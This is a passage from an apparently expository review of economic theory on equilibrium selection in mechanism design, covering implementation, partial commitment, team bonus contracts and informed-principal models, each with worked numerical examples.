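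Such ties are rare. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the sender's equilibrium payoff is unique if every action that is optimal for the receiver at some belief is the only optimal action at another. Almost all receiver preferences satisfy this condition. But uniqueness doesn't guarantee the sender a good outcome. In every equilibrium, the prosecutor would get about 0.5 if the judge had even a slight preference for life sentences, but 0 if the judge had a slight preference for death sentences.

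The result also holds when the prosecutor's commitment is slightly imperfect. Suppose she cares only about the verdict and there is a small chance that she can secretly replace the investigation's findings. For almost all preferences of the judge, every equilibrium still gives her nearly the full commitment payoff, so it hardly matters whether she can steer the judge towards her favourite equilibrium. But she needs most of her commitment power. If she could always replace the findings, the investigation would be cheap talk, and in the standard example the judge would acquit everyone.

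## What if play settles on an equilibrium that is bad for the principal?

In the standard persuasion example, the prosecutor could secure almost her best payoff in every equilibrium by making the evidence slightly stronger. Many mechanisms have bad equilibria that are harder to remove. In a double auction, a buyer and a seller each name a price, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at a price in between. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that one equilibrium of this auction can realise as much of the gains from trade as any mechanism could, while others realise none. For example, if both valuations lie between 0 and 1, the seller might always ask for 1 and the buyer always offer 0. They never trade, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

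The players may prefer the equilibrium that the principal dislikes. Robert Wilson found that auctions for shares of a divisible good can have equilibria in which the bidders split the good at a very low price. Each bidder offers high prices for any quantity below their expected share, so the others don't try to take more. A seller who announced a more competitive equilibrium would be asking the bidders to accept lower profits.

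### Requiring every equilibrium to be good

Maskin's answer is full implementation, which requires a mechanism's equilibrium outcomes to be exactly those a given rule selects, whatever the players' preferences. He showed that this is possible only if the rule is monotonic. A monotonic rule that selects outcome x must still select x after any change in preferences that does not lower x relative to any other outcome in anyone's ranking.

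The Academy illustrates the condition with seven voters and the plurality rule, which elects the candidate with the most first places:

| Voters | Ranking before | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| 4 and 5 | b, a, c | b, a, c |
| 6 and 7 | c, b, a | b, a, c |

Candidate *a* has the most first places before the change, and *b* has the most after it. But *a* has not fallen in anyone's ranking, so plurality is not monotonic. Suppose a voting procedure has an equilibrium that elects *a* before the change. In that equilibrium, no voter can get a candidate they prefer to *a* by voting differently. This is still true after the change, because no voter has come to prefer another candidate to *a*. The same votes are therefore still an equilibrium and elect *a*, although plurality now selects *b*.

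Under Maskin's theorem, monotonicity is enough for full implementation if there are at least three players and the rule satisfies no veto power, meaning that it selects any outcome that all players but one rank first. The theorem therefore doesn't help a principal who faces a single agent. It also assumes that the players know one another's preferences. Later work extended it to private information, and Thomas Palfrey and Sanjay Srivastava modified the double auction so that all its equilibria are as efficient as private information allows.

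The mechanisms can be strange. In a standard version of the proof, each player reports everyone's preferences, an outcome and a whole number. If the reports disagree enough, the player who reported the highest number chooses the outcome. This removes unwanted equilibria because players who disagree about the outcome would keep trying to name a higher number.

Mathevet (2010), in *Supermodular mechanism design*, writes that mechanisms with only good equilibria are often "unreasonably complex", and asks how people could play an equilibrium of a game they may not understand. Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima designed a mechanism that comes arbitrarily close to the desired outcome if players repeatedly eliminate dominated strategies. However, getting closer requires more messages and more steps of reasoning, and the mechanism did poorly in experiments.

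Mathevet instead changes the payments so that people can reach the right equilibrium by learning. In one example, two people report how much they value a public good. Honesty is an equilibrium under the usual payments, but the first person wants to exaggerate when the second does, while the second wants to understate when the first exaggerates. If they keep adjusting to each other's past reports, they may cycle forever. Mathevet adds a payment that rewards each person for a high report when the other's report is above average. This payment averages zero if the other person is honest, so honesty remains an equilibrium, and in this example it becomes the only one.

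### Why full commitment guarantees so little

*Adversarial Elicitation*, by Andrei Iakovlev, studies the problem with a principal and a single agent. The agent knows the state but has the same preferences over the principal's actions in every state. Iakovlev judges each mechanism by the principal's lowest equilibrium payoff and looks for the mechanism that makes this payoff highest. This approach is called worst-case implementation.

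A variant of the head-office example shows why commitment alone doesn't help. A foundation with the same squared loss as the head office must fund a project that needs either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and only the applicant knows which. Every applicant now wants as much money as possible. The applicant's payoff rises steadily from 0 to 0.8 over the first 0.2 of funding, and then from 0.8 to 1 over the rest. If the foundation ignores the applicant and grants 0.5, its expected loss is 0.25, as before.

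Suppose the foundation commits to a choice between a certain grant of 0.2 and an 80% chance of 1. Both options are worth 0.8 to the applicant, so every pattern of choices is an equilibrium:

| Who takes the gamble | Foundation's expected loss |
|---|---|
| only applicants who need 1 | 0.12 |
| nobody | 0.34 |
| everybody | 0.50 |
| only applicants who need 0 | 0.72 |

In the head-office example, a slightly larger upper budget removed a harmful tie because managers with different needs ranked the budgets differently. That won't work here because all applicants have the same preferences, so any improvement to one option would make all of them choose it.

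Iakovlev proves that this problem is general. A fully committed principal can learn something only if the agent is indifferent between at least two messages. The agent may then choose between them at random, and a principal who responds to random messages can do no better than by ignoring them. Without any commitment, the game is cheap talk and has a babbling equilibrium. In both cases, the principal's guaranteed payoff is no higher than her payoff without communication.

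### Committing only part of the time

In Iakovlev's solution, the principal announces a plan that binds her only with probability χ. Otherwise, she can take whatever action she thinks best after hearing the agent's message. The agent chooses the message without knowing whether the plan will bind her.

In Iakovlev's binary example, the state is low or high, the messages are l and h, and the agent's payoff equals the principal's action, a number from 0 to 1. Half the time, the principal is bound by the plan, which prescribes action 0 after l and action 1 after h. Otherwise she is free, and if she believes that the state is high with probability μ, she takes action a(μ), which rises with μ from a(0) = 0 to a(1) = 1.

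Suppose the agent uses both messages in equilibrium. The messages' meanings then follow from the payoffs:

1. The agent has the same preferences in both states, so the two messages must be equally good. Otherwise the agent would only ever send the better one.
2. Message l pays ½ × 0 + ½ × a(μₗ), and message h pays ½ × 1 + ½ × a(μₕ), where μₗ and μₕ are the principal's beliefs after each message.
3. These are equal only if a(μₗ) − a(μₕ) = 1.
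4. Actions lie between 0 and 1, so a(μₗ) must be 1 and a(μₕ) must be 0. The principal is therefore certain that the state is high after l and low after h.
5. By Bayes' rule, the agent always sends l in the high state and h in the low state.

The agent reveals everything, but the messages have reversed meanings. Message h earns the agent a reward when the plan binds, so it must bring an equal penalty when the principal is free. The penalty is large enough only if the principal is certain that the state is low. The agent can't babble by mixing the messages at random, because a free principal would then respond to both in the same way, and the agent would strictly prefer h.

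This mechanism obtains the information but leaves the principal with a large expected loss. If her loss is the square of the difference between the action and a state of 0 or 1, she makes no error when she is free and the largest possible error when the plan binds. Her expected loss is 0.5. If the two states are equally likely, she could have reduced it to 0.25 by ignoring the agent.

### The optimal two-message mechanism

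The principal can reduce this cost by committing more often. Let U(yes) and U(no) be the agent's expected payoffs from the two messages when the plan binds. Let Δ be the largest difference in the agent's payoff that two messages could produce when the principal is free. Iakovlev's optimal mechanisms satisfy

χ × |U(yes) − U(no)| = (1 − χ) × Δ.

The agent is then indifferent only if the messages move the free principal's actions as far apart as possible. Iakovlev calls such messages polarizing. As χ approaches 1, the difference the plan needs shrinks to zero, so the plan can be almost the same as one that always binds. But at exactly χ = 1, the free principal's response no longer matters and the uninformative equilibria return.

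For the foundation, Δ is 1, because a free foundation would grant 0 to an applicant who revealed a need of 0 and 1 to one who revealed a need of 1. If the plan binds 90% of the time, the two options must differ by 1/9 in value when it does. The foundation can keep the certain grant of 0.2 and cut the chance of winning the gamble from 80% to about 69%. If applicants use both options, those who need nothing must take the certain grant and those who need 1 must take the gamble. Each option is worth 0.72:

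- **The certain grant** is worth 0.8 when the plan binds and nothing when the foundation is free.
- **The gamble** is worth about 0.69 when the plan binds and 1 when the foundation is free.

The foundation's expected loss is about 0.158. If the plan binds 99% of the time, the loss falls to about 0.124, close to the 0.12 in the best equilibrium under full commitment.

Iakovlev proves that with two states and only one polarizing messaging strategy, the principal can get arbitrarily close to her best full-commitment payoff in this way. With more states, she usually has to accept less. Under further conditions, the best mechanism still uses only two messages, however much the agent knows. Additional messages can create less informative equilibria that produce the same actions when the principal is free, so any change to the plan that removes them also removes honest reporting.

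In one example, an insurer faces three equally likely types of applicant. Its payoff is about 0.21 without communication and 0.23 if it asks only whether the applicant is the safest type. With full commitment it could get 0.27, but only in the equilibrium that is best for the insurer.

Iakovlev's main application is automated decision-making, in which an algorithm follows the plan in a share χ of cases and a human decides the rest. In the model, the chance of facing a human keeps the agent's reports informative, which improves the algorithm's decisions, whereas many studies compare how accurate algorithms and humans are on their own. Full automation is never optimal by the worst-case standard, though the share of cases left to humans can be very small.

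### The equilibria that the guarantee excludes

Iakovlev's guarantee does not cover equilibria in which the agent sends the same message in every state. Iakovlev excludes them by assumption and acknowledges that the mechanisms cannot eliminate them.

In the binary example, suppose the agent always sends h. The agent then gets ½ from the plan plus half of the action that a free principal would take under the prior. Sending l would give the agent at most ½, even if a free principal responded with action 1. Pooling on h is therefore an equilibrium whatever the principal would believe after l, so neither D1 nor any other restriction on those beliefs can remove it. The agent also prefers it to the informative equilibrium, which gives the agent ½ in both states.

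The foundation has the same problem. If its plan binds 90% of the time and every applicant takes the certain grant, its expected loss is about 0.33, more than it would lose by ignoring the applicant. Applicants get about 0.81 instead of 0.72, regardless of need. Every mechanism of this kind has such an equilibrium, since the agent can always pool on the message with the best committed payoff if the principal would interpret other messages unfavourably. Partial commitment therefore guarantees the principal no more than full commitment does when pooling equilibria are included.

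Iakovlev defends the assumption with experimental evidence from Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang that people tend to avoid pooling. Their subjects played Crawford–Sobel cheap-talk games and were more informative than theory predicts, but people who behave this way might still pool when a mechanism pays them more for it.

### Contracts that must work in every equilibrium

A principal can also face multiple equilibria when agents have no private information but must coordinate their effort. *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2003) studies a team in which the principal sees only whether the whole project succeeds. *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2020) works through a version with two workers. Suppose working costs each of them 1. The project succeeds for certain if both work, half the time if only one works, and a quarter of the time if neither does. The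 principal can promise each worker a bonus for success.

If the other worker works, a bonus of b makes working worthwhile when b − 1 ≥ b/2, so b must be at least 2. If the other shirks, the condition is b/2 − 1 ≥ b/4, so b must be at least 4. Bonuses of 2 each, 4 in total, are therefore enough for an equilibrium in which both work. But there is also one in which both shirk, and slightly larger bonuses don't remove it.

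To rule out shirking, the principal must give one worker slightly more than 4, so that this worker will work whatever the other does. The other worker, knowing this, needs only slightly more than 2, even though the two workers are identical. The total is about 6, which is 50% more than the cheapest contract with a good equilibrium.

The extra cost grows quickly with team size if each shirker still halves the chance of success. Three workers need bonuses of 8, 4 and 2, for a total of 14 instead of 6. Ten workers need a total of 2,046 instead of 20.

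Halac and colleagues show that the principal can pay less by keeping the bonuses private. Suppose worker 1 is equally likely to get a bonus of 4 or 2, and only worker 1 knows which. Worker 2 knows that worker 1 will certainly work if the bonus is 4, so a bonus of about 2.67 is enough to make worker 2 work. Worker 1 can rely on worker 2 working, and so will work even for 2. The expected total is about 5.67. If both workers are unsure who has the stronger incentive, the total can fall to about 5.33, with almost equal bonuses. Private bonuses reduce the total only if the workers can't show each other their contracts.

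*Treating Equals Unequally* (Goerg, Kube and Zultan, 2009) tested in the laboratory whether unequal pay helps identical workers to coordinate. Groups of three decided whether to work on a joint project, where each additional worker raised output by more than the last. In one treatment, everyone earned 4 per unit of output, so all working and all shirking were both equilibria. In another, they earned 3, 4 and 5. The worker paid 5 then gained by working regardless of what the others did, which gave the worker paid 4 a reason to work, and then the worker paid 3.

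Participants worked 91.7% of the time with unequal pay and 72.2% of the time with equal pay, although the total rate of pay was the same. With only 23 groups, the difference just misses significance at the 5% level. It is still notable because even a mild dislike of unequal pay could, in theory, have led the worst-paid worker to shirk. Equal pay didn't lead to the worst equilibrium either, since participants mostly chose to work.

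The coordination problem is less severe when each additional contribution adds less than the last. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025) reports that, in this case, one can efficiently compute a contract under which every equilibrium gives the principal at least a fixed fraction of her best possible payoff.

### What might happen and what she can count on

Best-case selection shows what a principal could achieve if the players reach the equilibrium she prefers, while worst-case selection shows what she can count on whichever equilibrium they reach. If the two workers can see each other's bonuses, getting both to work costs her at least 4 under best-case selection and at least 6 under worst-case selection, but neither figure determines which contract she should choose.

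Suppose success is worth 20 to her. With two bonuses of 2, she gets 16 if both work and 4 if both shirk. With the unequal bonuses, she gets 14 for certain. The equal bonuses are therefore better for her under best-case selection, but the unequal ones are better under worst-case selection. If she maximises her expected payoff, she prefers the unequal bonuses when she thinks the chance that both would shirk under the equal ones is above 1/6.

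That chance depends partly on whether the agents would want to leave the bad equilibrium. Two workers who both shirk would be better off if both worked, so they could agree to switch. In lecture slides from 2024, Winter shows that the cheaper, equal bonuses are enough if workers can coordinate this way. But Wilson's bidders and the foundation's applicants gain from the equilibria that hurt the principal, so letting them talk to one another, or asking them which equilibrium they prefer, would not protect her.

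## Do D1 and principal-optimal selection agree when the principal has the private information?

A principal who designs a contract often knows something the agent would like to know. A seller may know how good the product is, and a firm may know how likely a project is to succeed. The principal is then the sender, and the contract she proposes is a signal. Mylovanov and Tröger (2025), in *Neo-Optimum*, give the example of a seller who offers a warranty. The buyer may pay more both because the warranty is useful and because the offer suggests that the product is good.

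When the principal has the private information, D1 and principal-optimal selection agree in some games, but in others D1 selects the equilibrium that every type of principal likes least. There are reasons to use either method. The principal's proposal is a signal, so D1 can restrict what the agent concludes from an unexpected proposal. The principal also writes the rules, which is the usual reason for studying her favourite equilibrium.

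### Proposals that reveal nothing

In *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, Myerson (1983) describes a dilemma. The principal must choose the same mechanism whatever she knows if she is to conceal her information, but that information may affect which mechanism she prefers.

Myerson's inscrutability principle simplifies the problem by allowing a theorist to assume that all types of principal propose the same mechanism. Suppose that one type would propose mechanism A and another would propose B, and that the agent would accept either. Let both types instead propose a larger mechanism that lets the principal pick A or B after the agent accepts. Each type picks the mechanism it would have proposed, so the agent learns from the pick what he would have learned from the original proposal. The outcome is the same, but the agent learns nothing from the proposal of the larger mechanism.

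The agent may still learn the principal's type later. In the job market, for example, every worker could propose the same menu of education levels and wages, and the two types could then choose different items from it.

### What every type can secure

Suppose workers in the two-type job market propose contracts to an employer, who accepts if the expected profit is not negative. A rejected worker gets 0, and no wage can exceed 2. A worker could propose a menu that offers either no education at a wage of 1 or one unit of education at a wage of 2. The low type is indifferent and takes the first option, while the high type takes the second. (Slightly more education in the second option would remove the tie.) The employer breaks even on each type, so he can accept the menu whatever he believes about the worker. The low type can therefore secure 1 and the high type 1.5, which are their payoffs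 in the Riley outcome.

*The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal, II* (Maskin and Tirole, 1992) bases its analysis on a general version of this idea. An allocation specifies an outcome for each type of principal. The Rothschild–Stiglitz–Wilson (RSW) allocation is the best one for every type among those where no type gains by imitating another and the agent would accept even if he knew the principal's type. Myerson calls an allocation "safe" if the agent would go along with it whichever type he faced, so the RSW allocation is the best safe one.

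Maskin and Tirole find that an allocation is an equilibrium outcome exactly when it is feasible and gives every type at least its RSW payoff. Feasible means that no type gains by imitating another and that the agent is willing to accept under his prior belief. One half of the result is immediate, because a type who got less than its RSW payoff would propose the RSW allocation instead. The other half requires a belief that deters each alternative proposal, which one can find as follows:

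1. Find a mix of types for which no feasible allocation improves on the RSW allocation for one type without hurting another.
2. Imagine a principal drawn from this mix who must choose between her RSW payoff and some new mechanism.
3. In an equilibrium of this imaginary game, every type gets at least its RSW payoff. Because of how we chose the mix, no type can get more. The agent's belief after the new mechanism must therefore lead to play that benefits no type.
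4. Give the agent the same belief in the original game. No type then gains by proposing the new mechanism.

The first step can fail, so the result requires that a suitable mix exist that gives every type positive probability, as *Informed Principal Problems in Bilateral Trading* (Nishimura, 2021) states. *On the Informed Principal Model with Common Values* (Dosis, 2016) gives conditions for characterising the equilibria and reports results that differ significantly from Maskin and Tirole's. *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal* (Tisljar, 2002) extends the characterisation to any distribution of types, including continuous ones, for pure strategies that satisfy some regularity conditions.

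### The two-type job market again

Workers can improve on the RSW allocation only if the employer loses money on one type and makes it back on the other. Suppose the contract pays the low type 1 + x without education and the high type 2 − y. With a share p of low types, the employer breaks even if px = (1 − p)y. The high type needs 1 − x − y units of education to deter imitation, so its payoff is

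2 − y − (1 − x − y)/2 = 1.5 + (x − y)/2.

The high type therefore gains from subsidising the low type if x is greater than y, which is the case when low types are in the minority. The subsidy lowers the high type's wage, but it also makes the low type less eager to imitate, so the high type needs less education. With 10% low types, three of the possible allocations are:

| Wages: low, high | High type's education | Payoffs: low, high |
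|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1, 1.5 |
| 1.45, 1.95 | 0.5 | 1.45, 1.7 |
| 1.9, 1.9 | 0 | 1.9, 1.9 |

All three are equilibrium outcomes. When workers could choose only their education, the outcome in the first row was the best separating equilibrium, and in others the high type got as little as 1. Letting workers propose a menu removes those other equilibria, so the first-row outcome is now the worst equilibrium for both types.

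If low types are the majority, y is greater than x, so any subsidy leaves the high type with less than 1.5. The RSW payoffs are then the only ones possible in equilibrium, so selection cannot change the payoffs. Myerson calls the RSW allocation in this case a strong solution, meaning that it is safe and no feasible allocation improves on it for one type without hurting another. Myerson shows that a strong solution also satisfies the most demanding selection criterion in his paper, and Tisljar shows that it passes several refinements related to the intuitive criterion. The methods conflict when a better feasible allocation exists.

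### Which equilibrium is best for the principal?

With 10% low types, both types of worker prefer pooling without education, so it is clearly the principal's favourite. The types disagree in the three-type market, where high types slightly prefer pooling with only medium types to pooling with everyone, while low and medium types prefer that everyone pools. When workers propose contracts, both outcomes are equilibria, because both give each type at least its RSW payoff.

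Mylovanov and Tröger object to ranking equilibria by the principal's expected payoff before she learns her type, because the ranking depends on how one scales each type's payoffs. This expected payoff is higher when all types pool. If we multiplied the high type's payoffs by 100, nobody would behave differently, but the other equilibrium would have the higher expected payoff.

Myerson proposed two criteria that do not require an average:

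- **A core mechanism** is one that no group of types can block. A group can block a mechanism if all its members prefer an alternative that would still work if the agents knew only that the principal belonged to the group, or to any larger group containing it.
- **A neutral optimum** is a mechanism that remains unblocked under every notion of blocking that satisfies Myerson's axioms. One axiom protects strong solutions from being blocked, and another links the answers in related problems. Myerson interprets a neutral optimum as a fair compromise between the principal's types, and proves that at least one exists in the finite problems that the paper covers.

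In the job market with 10% low types, the two types together block the RSW allocation, since both prefer to pool and the employer would accept. High types cannot block pooling on their own. They would prefer to offer 0.15 units of education for a wage of 1.99, but the employer would lose money on that contract if low types offered it too. Pooling is therefore a core mechanism, and Mylovanov and Tröger show that it is also the neutral optimum.

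### Why refinements select the worst equilibrium

The intuitive criterion, by contrast, rules out pooling. The low type would lose by leaving the pool to make the high type's offer, as it would when workers could choose only their education, so the employer must attribute the offer to the high type and accept it.

A similar offer rules out every equilibrium that gives workers more than their RSW payoffs. In each one, the high type earns less than 2, so it can propose slightly more education for a slightly higher wage, on terms the low type would refuse. Nishimura says that Maskin and Tirole proved the general result that only the RSW allocation passes the intuitive criterion when the principal alone has private information.

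D1 also protects the RSW allocation from a proposal that would help everyone. Suppose a worker unexpectedly offers to work without education for 1.85. Average productivity is 1.9, so an employer who kept the prior belief would accept, and either type of worker would be much better off. But a rejected worker gets nothing. The low type, who can otherwise get 1, would make the offer if the chance of acceptance were above 0.54. The high type, who can otherwise get 1.5, would need a chance above 0.81. D1 therefore requires the employer to treat the offer as proof of low productivity and reject it.

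### What this costs in asset, software and debt markets

Nishimura finds the same pattern in a model of bilateral trade where both sides have private information. The seller knows something that affects the good's value to both sides, as a dealer in financial assets might, and the buyer knows his own taste. An allocation passes the intuitive criterion only if it gives the seller her RSW payoffs, which are the lowest she gets in any equilibrium. At least one such allocation also passes NWBR, which is stricter than D1.

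A small example with an uninformed buyer shows how gains from trade can be lost. A bad asset is worth 0 to the seller and 1 to the buyer, while a good asset is worth 2 to the seller and 3 to the buyer, so trade always creates a gain of 1. In the RSW allocation, the seller of a bad asset sells it for 1. The seller of a good asset asks for 3 but sells with probability only 1/3, since a higher probability would attract sellers of bad assets. If 10% of assets are bad, the expected gain from trade is 0.4. In another equilibrium, every asset sells for 2.8 and the expected gain is 1. The intuitive criterion removes this equilibrium because the seller of a good asset could propose to trade at 2.9 with probability 0.95, which would benefit her but not the seller of a bad asset.

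The buyer's private information makes the general proof harder. If the buyer doesn't know the seller's type, honest reporting only has to be optimal for him on average across her types. One type of seller can then give him strong incentives while another gives him weak ones, and both might gain from not revealing their type. Nishimura shows that this advantage disappears when each valuation is the sum of a part that depends on the seller's type and a part that depends on the buyer's. Any equilibrium better than the RSW allocation then leaves the buyer with a surplus from some type of seller, who can profitably reveal herself and ask for more.

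The refined equilibria need not separate the types. In *From Doubt to Devotion* (Gan and Wu, 2025), the seller of a digital service, such as software, knows whether the service suits the buyer. The buyer learns this by using it, because a good match occasionally produces a noticeable benefit and a bad match never does. The seller can commit to any schedule of access and prices. She would earn the most on average by selling the whole service at the start.

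Suppose the service lasts five periods and a good match produces one benefit per period on average, worth between 0.9 and 1.1 with every value equally likely. If the buyer thinks a good match has probability 0.8, he will pay 4 at the start. A seller with a good match could instead offer a free trial. The most profitable trial lasts about 1.5 periods, by which time 78% of well-matched buyers have noticed a benefit. They will pay 0.9 per period for the remaining 3.5, so the seller expects about 2.45. This is less than 4, so selling everything at the start is an equilibrium. If the buyer thought a good match had probability 0.4, he would pay only 2 at the start, and selling everything then would not be an equilibrium.

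D1 removes the sale at the start in both cases. A seller with a good match can propose to charge less at the start and more after a trial, which is less attractive to a seller with a bad match, whose buyers never pay for more. Gan and Wu prove that among equilibria in which the seller offers trials, D1 leaves only those with the same length and later price as the free trial. They differ only in the price of the trial itself, which in this example can be at most about 1.4. A seller with a good match then gets less than 3.9 and one with a bad match at most 1.4, when both could have had 4. (Gan and Wu print that this comparison holds when the buyer is pessimistic, but their formulas imply that he must be optimistic.)

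For any prior, both types of seller do better under the trial mechanism that is best for a seller with a good match than under any mechanism that survives D1. D1 therefore excludes all core mechanisms and neutral optima. In this model, having data about her customers can make a seller worse off. If she could sell only at the start, the efficient sale would survive D1, because both types would care only about the price.

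In Li's (2026) *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, the principal privately knows how tempted she will be to break her promise. In Li's example, the principal is a firm that offers an interest rate r, and an investor chooses how much to lend. A loan of i is worth 2i to the firm and costs the investor i + i²/2. The firm can repay i(1 + r) or default and lose its endowment to the investor. 20% of firms are weak, with an endowment of 0.1, and the rest are strong, with an endowment above 0.3.

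In one equilibrium, both types offer a rate of 0.5 and the investor lends 0.2. Strong firms repay 0.3, while weak firms default and lose 0.1. A strong firm could instead offer a rate just below 0.2. If the investor were sure of repayment, he would still lend almost 0.2, and the strong firm's payoff would rise from 0.1 to almost 0.16. A weak firm would default at either rate, so it cares only about the size of the loan, which would be slightly smaller. Under the intuitive criterion, the investor therefore attributes the lower rate to strong firms, so the equilibrium fails the criterion.

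Only one outcome survives. Both types offer a rate of about 0.092, the highest that a weak firm can credibly promise:

| Equilibrium | Strong firm's payoff | Weak firm's payoff | Investor's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of 0.5, weak firms default | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| Rate of 0.092, all firms repay | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.004 |

Everyone is worse off in the surviving equilibrium, including the strong firms whose possible deviation ruled out the other equilibrium. Li proves more generally that every type earns only what the type with the least commitment power would earn if the agent knew its type. The result also holds under D1.

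### Models that reach other conclusions

*The Informed Principal with Agent Moral Hazard* (Clark, 2021) studies agents who choose how hard to work after accepting a contract. In the main example, a task's quality θ is 2 or 4 with equal probability, and the firm knows which. A worker who exerts effort e produces an expected profit of θe at a personal cost of e²/2. The firm offers the worker a share of the profit and a fixed payment, which can be negative.

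If the worker knew the task's quality, the firm would give the worker all the profit and charge a fee of 2 for the worse task or 8 for the better one. If the firm had to choose a contract before learning the quality, it would charge 5 for both. The fee of 5 is still an equilibrium when the firm knows the quality, but a refinement that Clark calls payoff-plausibility removes it. A firm with the better task could instead keep 10% of the profit and charge a fee of 4. If this offer convinced the worker that the task was good, the firm would get 5.44, which is more than 5. A firm with the worse task would get at most 4.72 from the same offer, so only the firm with the better task has a reason to make it.

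In this example, payoff-plausibility removes every equilibrium that is Pareto-optimal for the two types of firm. In the broad class of models that Clark studies, where the principal's type and the agent's effort are complements, every type gets at least its best safe payoff, and some pooling outcomes that are more efficient than the best safe allocation can survive. Pooling is more likely to survive if the contract lets the principal choose some of her actions later, while the types typically separate if the contract must specify everything.

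The refinement also removes some equilibria that are bad for the principal. In Maskin and Tirole's model, she can secure her RSW payoffs because the agent only has to accept. In Clark's model, a pessimistic agent might accept the same contract and then make little effort, so without a refinement some equilibria can be worse for the principal than the best safe allocation.

The conflict is also smaller if the principal's information concerns only her own goals, such as how much she would like to keep the item she is selling. Maskin and Tirole (1990), in *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal*, find that equilibria in this case are generally isolated from one another and Pareto-optimal for the principal's types. Mylovanov and Tröger (2026), in *Neutral optimum in private-values settings*, add that every neutral optimum in this case also passes a strong version of Farrell's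 test for credible new statements.

Mylovanov and Tröger (2025) argue against treating an informed principal as an ordinary sender. They find it implausible that she would propose a mechanism that gives all her types less than another mechanism would under the prior belief. Their alternative, neo-optimum, starts from Farrell's test. In the job market with 10% low types, no feasible payoffs pass that test, so they relax it. A neo-optimum must be feasible and give every type at least as much as it gets in some payoff vector that passes the test or is the limit of vectors that pass.

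Pooling, which gives each type 1.9, meets this condition. Payoffs of 1.8 for the low type and slightly more than 1.9 for the high type would pass Farrell's test, although no contract can deliver them. As the high type's payoff falls towards 1.9, these payoffs approach 1.8 and 1.9, and pooling gives each type at least that much. The RSW payoffs of 1 and 1.5 do not meet the condition. When low types are the majority, the RSW allocation is the only neo-optimum. Every neutral optimum is a neo-optimum, so a neo-optimum exists in every problem that Myerson's existence theorem covers.

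Mylovanov and Tröger also point out that even defining equilibrium is difficult in these games. The effect of a proposal depends on what the agent then believes and on how both sides play the proposed mechanism, which may have several equilibria for some beliefs and none for others. Myerson allows any mechanism with finitely many messages. Maskin and Tirole restrict the payoffs that a mechanism can produce. For every belief, these payoffs must form a non-empty convex set, and small changes in belief must not make new payoffs appear suddenly. Each approach allows some mechanisms that the other excludes. Mylovanov and Tröger show that a neo-optimum is an equilibrium under both, so their criterion doesn't depend on this choice.

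### What each method gives up

Refinements have this effect because a better equilibrium usually requires the agent to lose on one type and gain on another. The type on which he gains has a reason to reveal itself and ask for better terms. A refinement lets it do so without changing the agent's view of the original proposal, the step Stiglitz criticised. The types then often separate, but they pool on poor terms if the better type runs out of ways to distinguish itself, as in the software example, or if the weaker type can imitate any better offer, as in the debt example.

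A theorist who uses refinements must accept that the principal can design any contract but cannot persuade the agent to interpret it in a way that would benefit every type of principal. The predicted outcome, like the Riley outcome, often does not depend on how common each type is.

A theorist who selects the principal's favourite equilibrium must explain why the agent doesn't trust an offer that only one type would want to make. In the job market example, the employer only has to keep the prior belief after seeing the offer of 0.15 units of education for a wage of 1.99. The employer then expects a productivity of 1.9 and rejects the offer. It is harder to justify a particular way of weighing the principal's types when they prefer different equilibria.

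Applying D1 first and then choosing the best surviving equilibrium, as in the deterrence model, would not resolve the conflict. In the software example, this would determine the price of the trial, but both types of seller would still do worse than if they sold everything at the start.

The choice of method can also change a paper's policy advice. Li notes that earlier work on principals with hidden commitment power selected equilibria that were Pareto-optimal or best for the principal, and found that the hidden information shaped the contract. Li finds that this information has no effect on the contract, and suggests that the results differ because of either how those papers selected equilibria or the repeated relationships they studied. Suppose the share of strong firms in the debt example rises from 80% to 90%. In the equilibrium with a rate of 0.5, the investor would lend 0.35 instead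 of 0.2, provided strong firms have enough at stake to repay the larger loan. In the equilibrium that survives the intuitive criterion, lending would stay at 0.092. It would rise only if the weakest firms became more creditworthy, or if a credit rating let investors tell some of the stronger firms apart from them.
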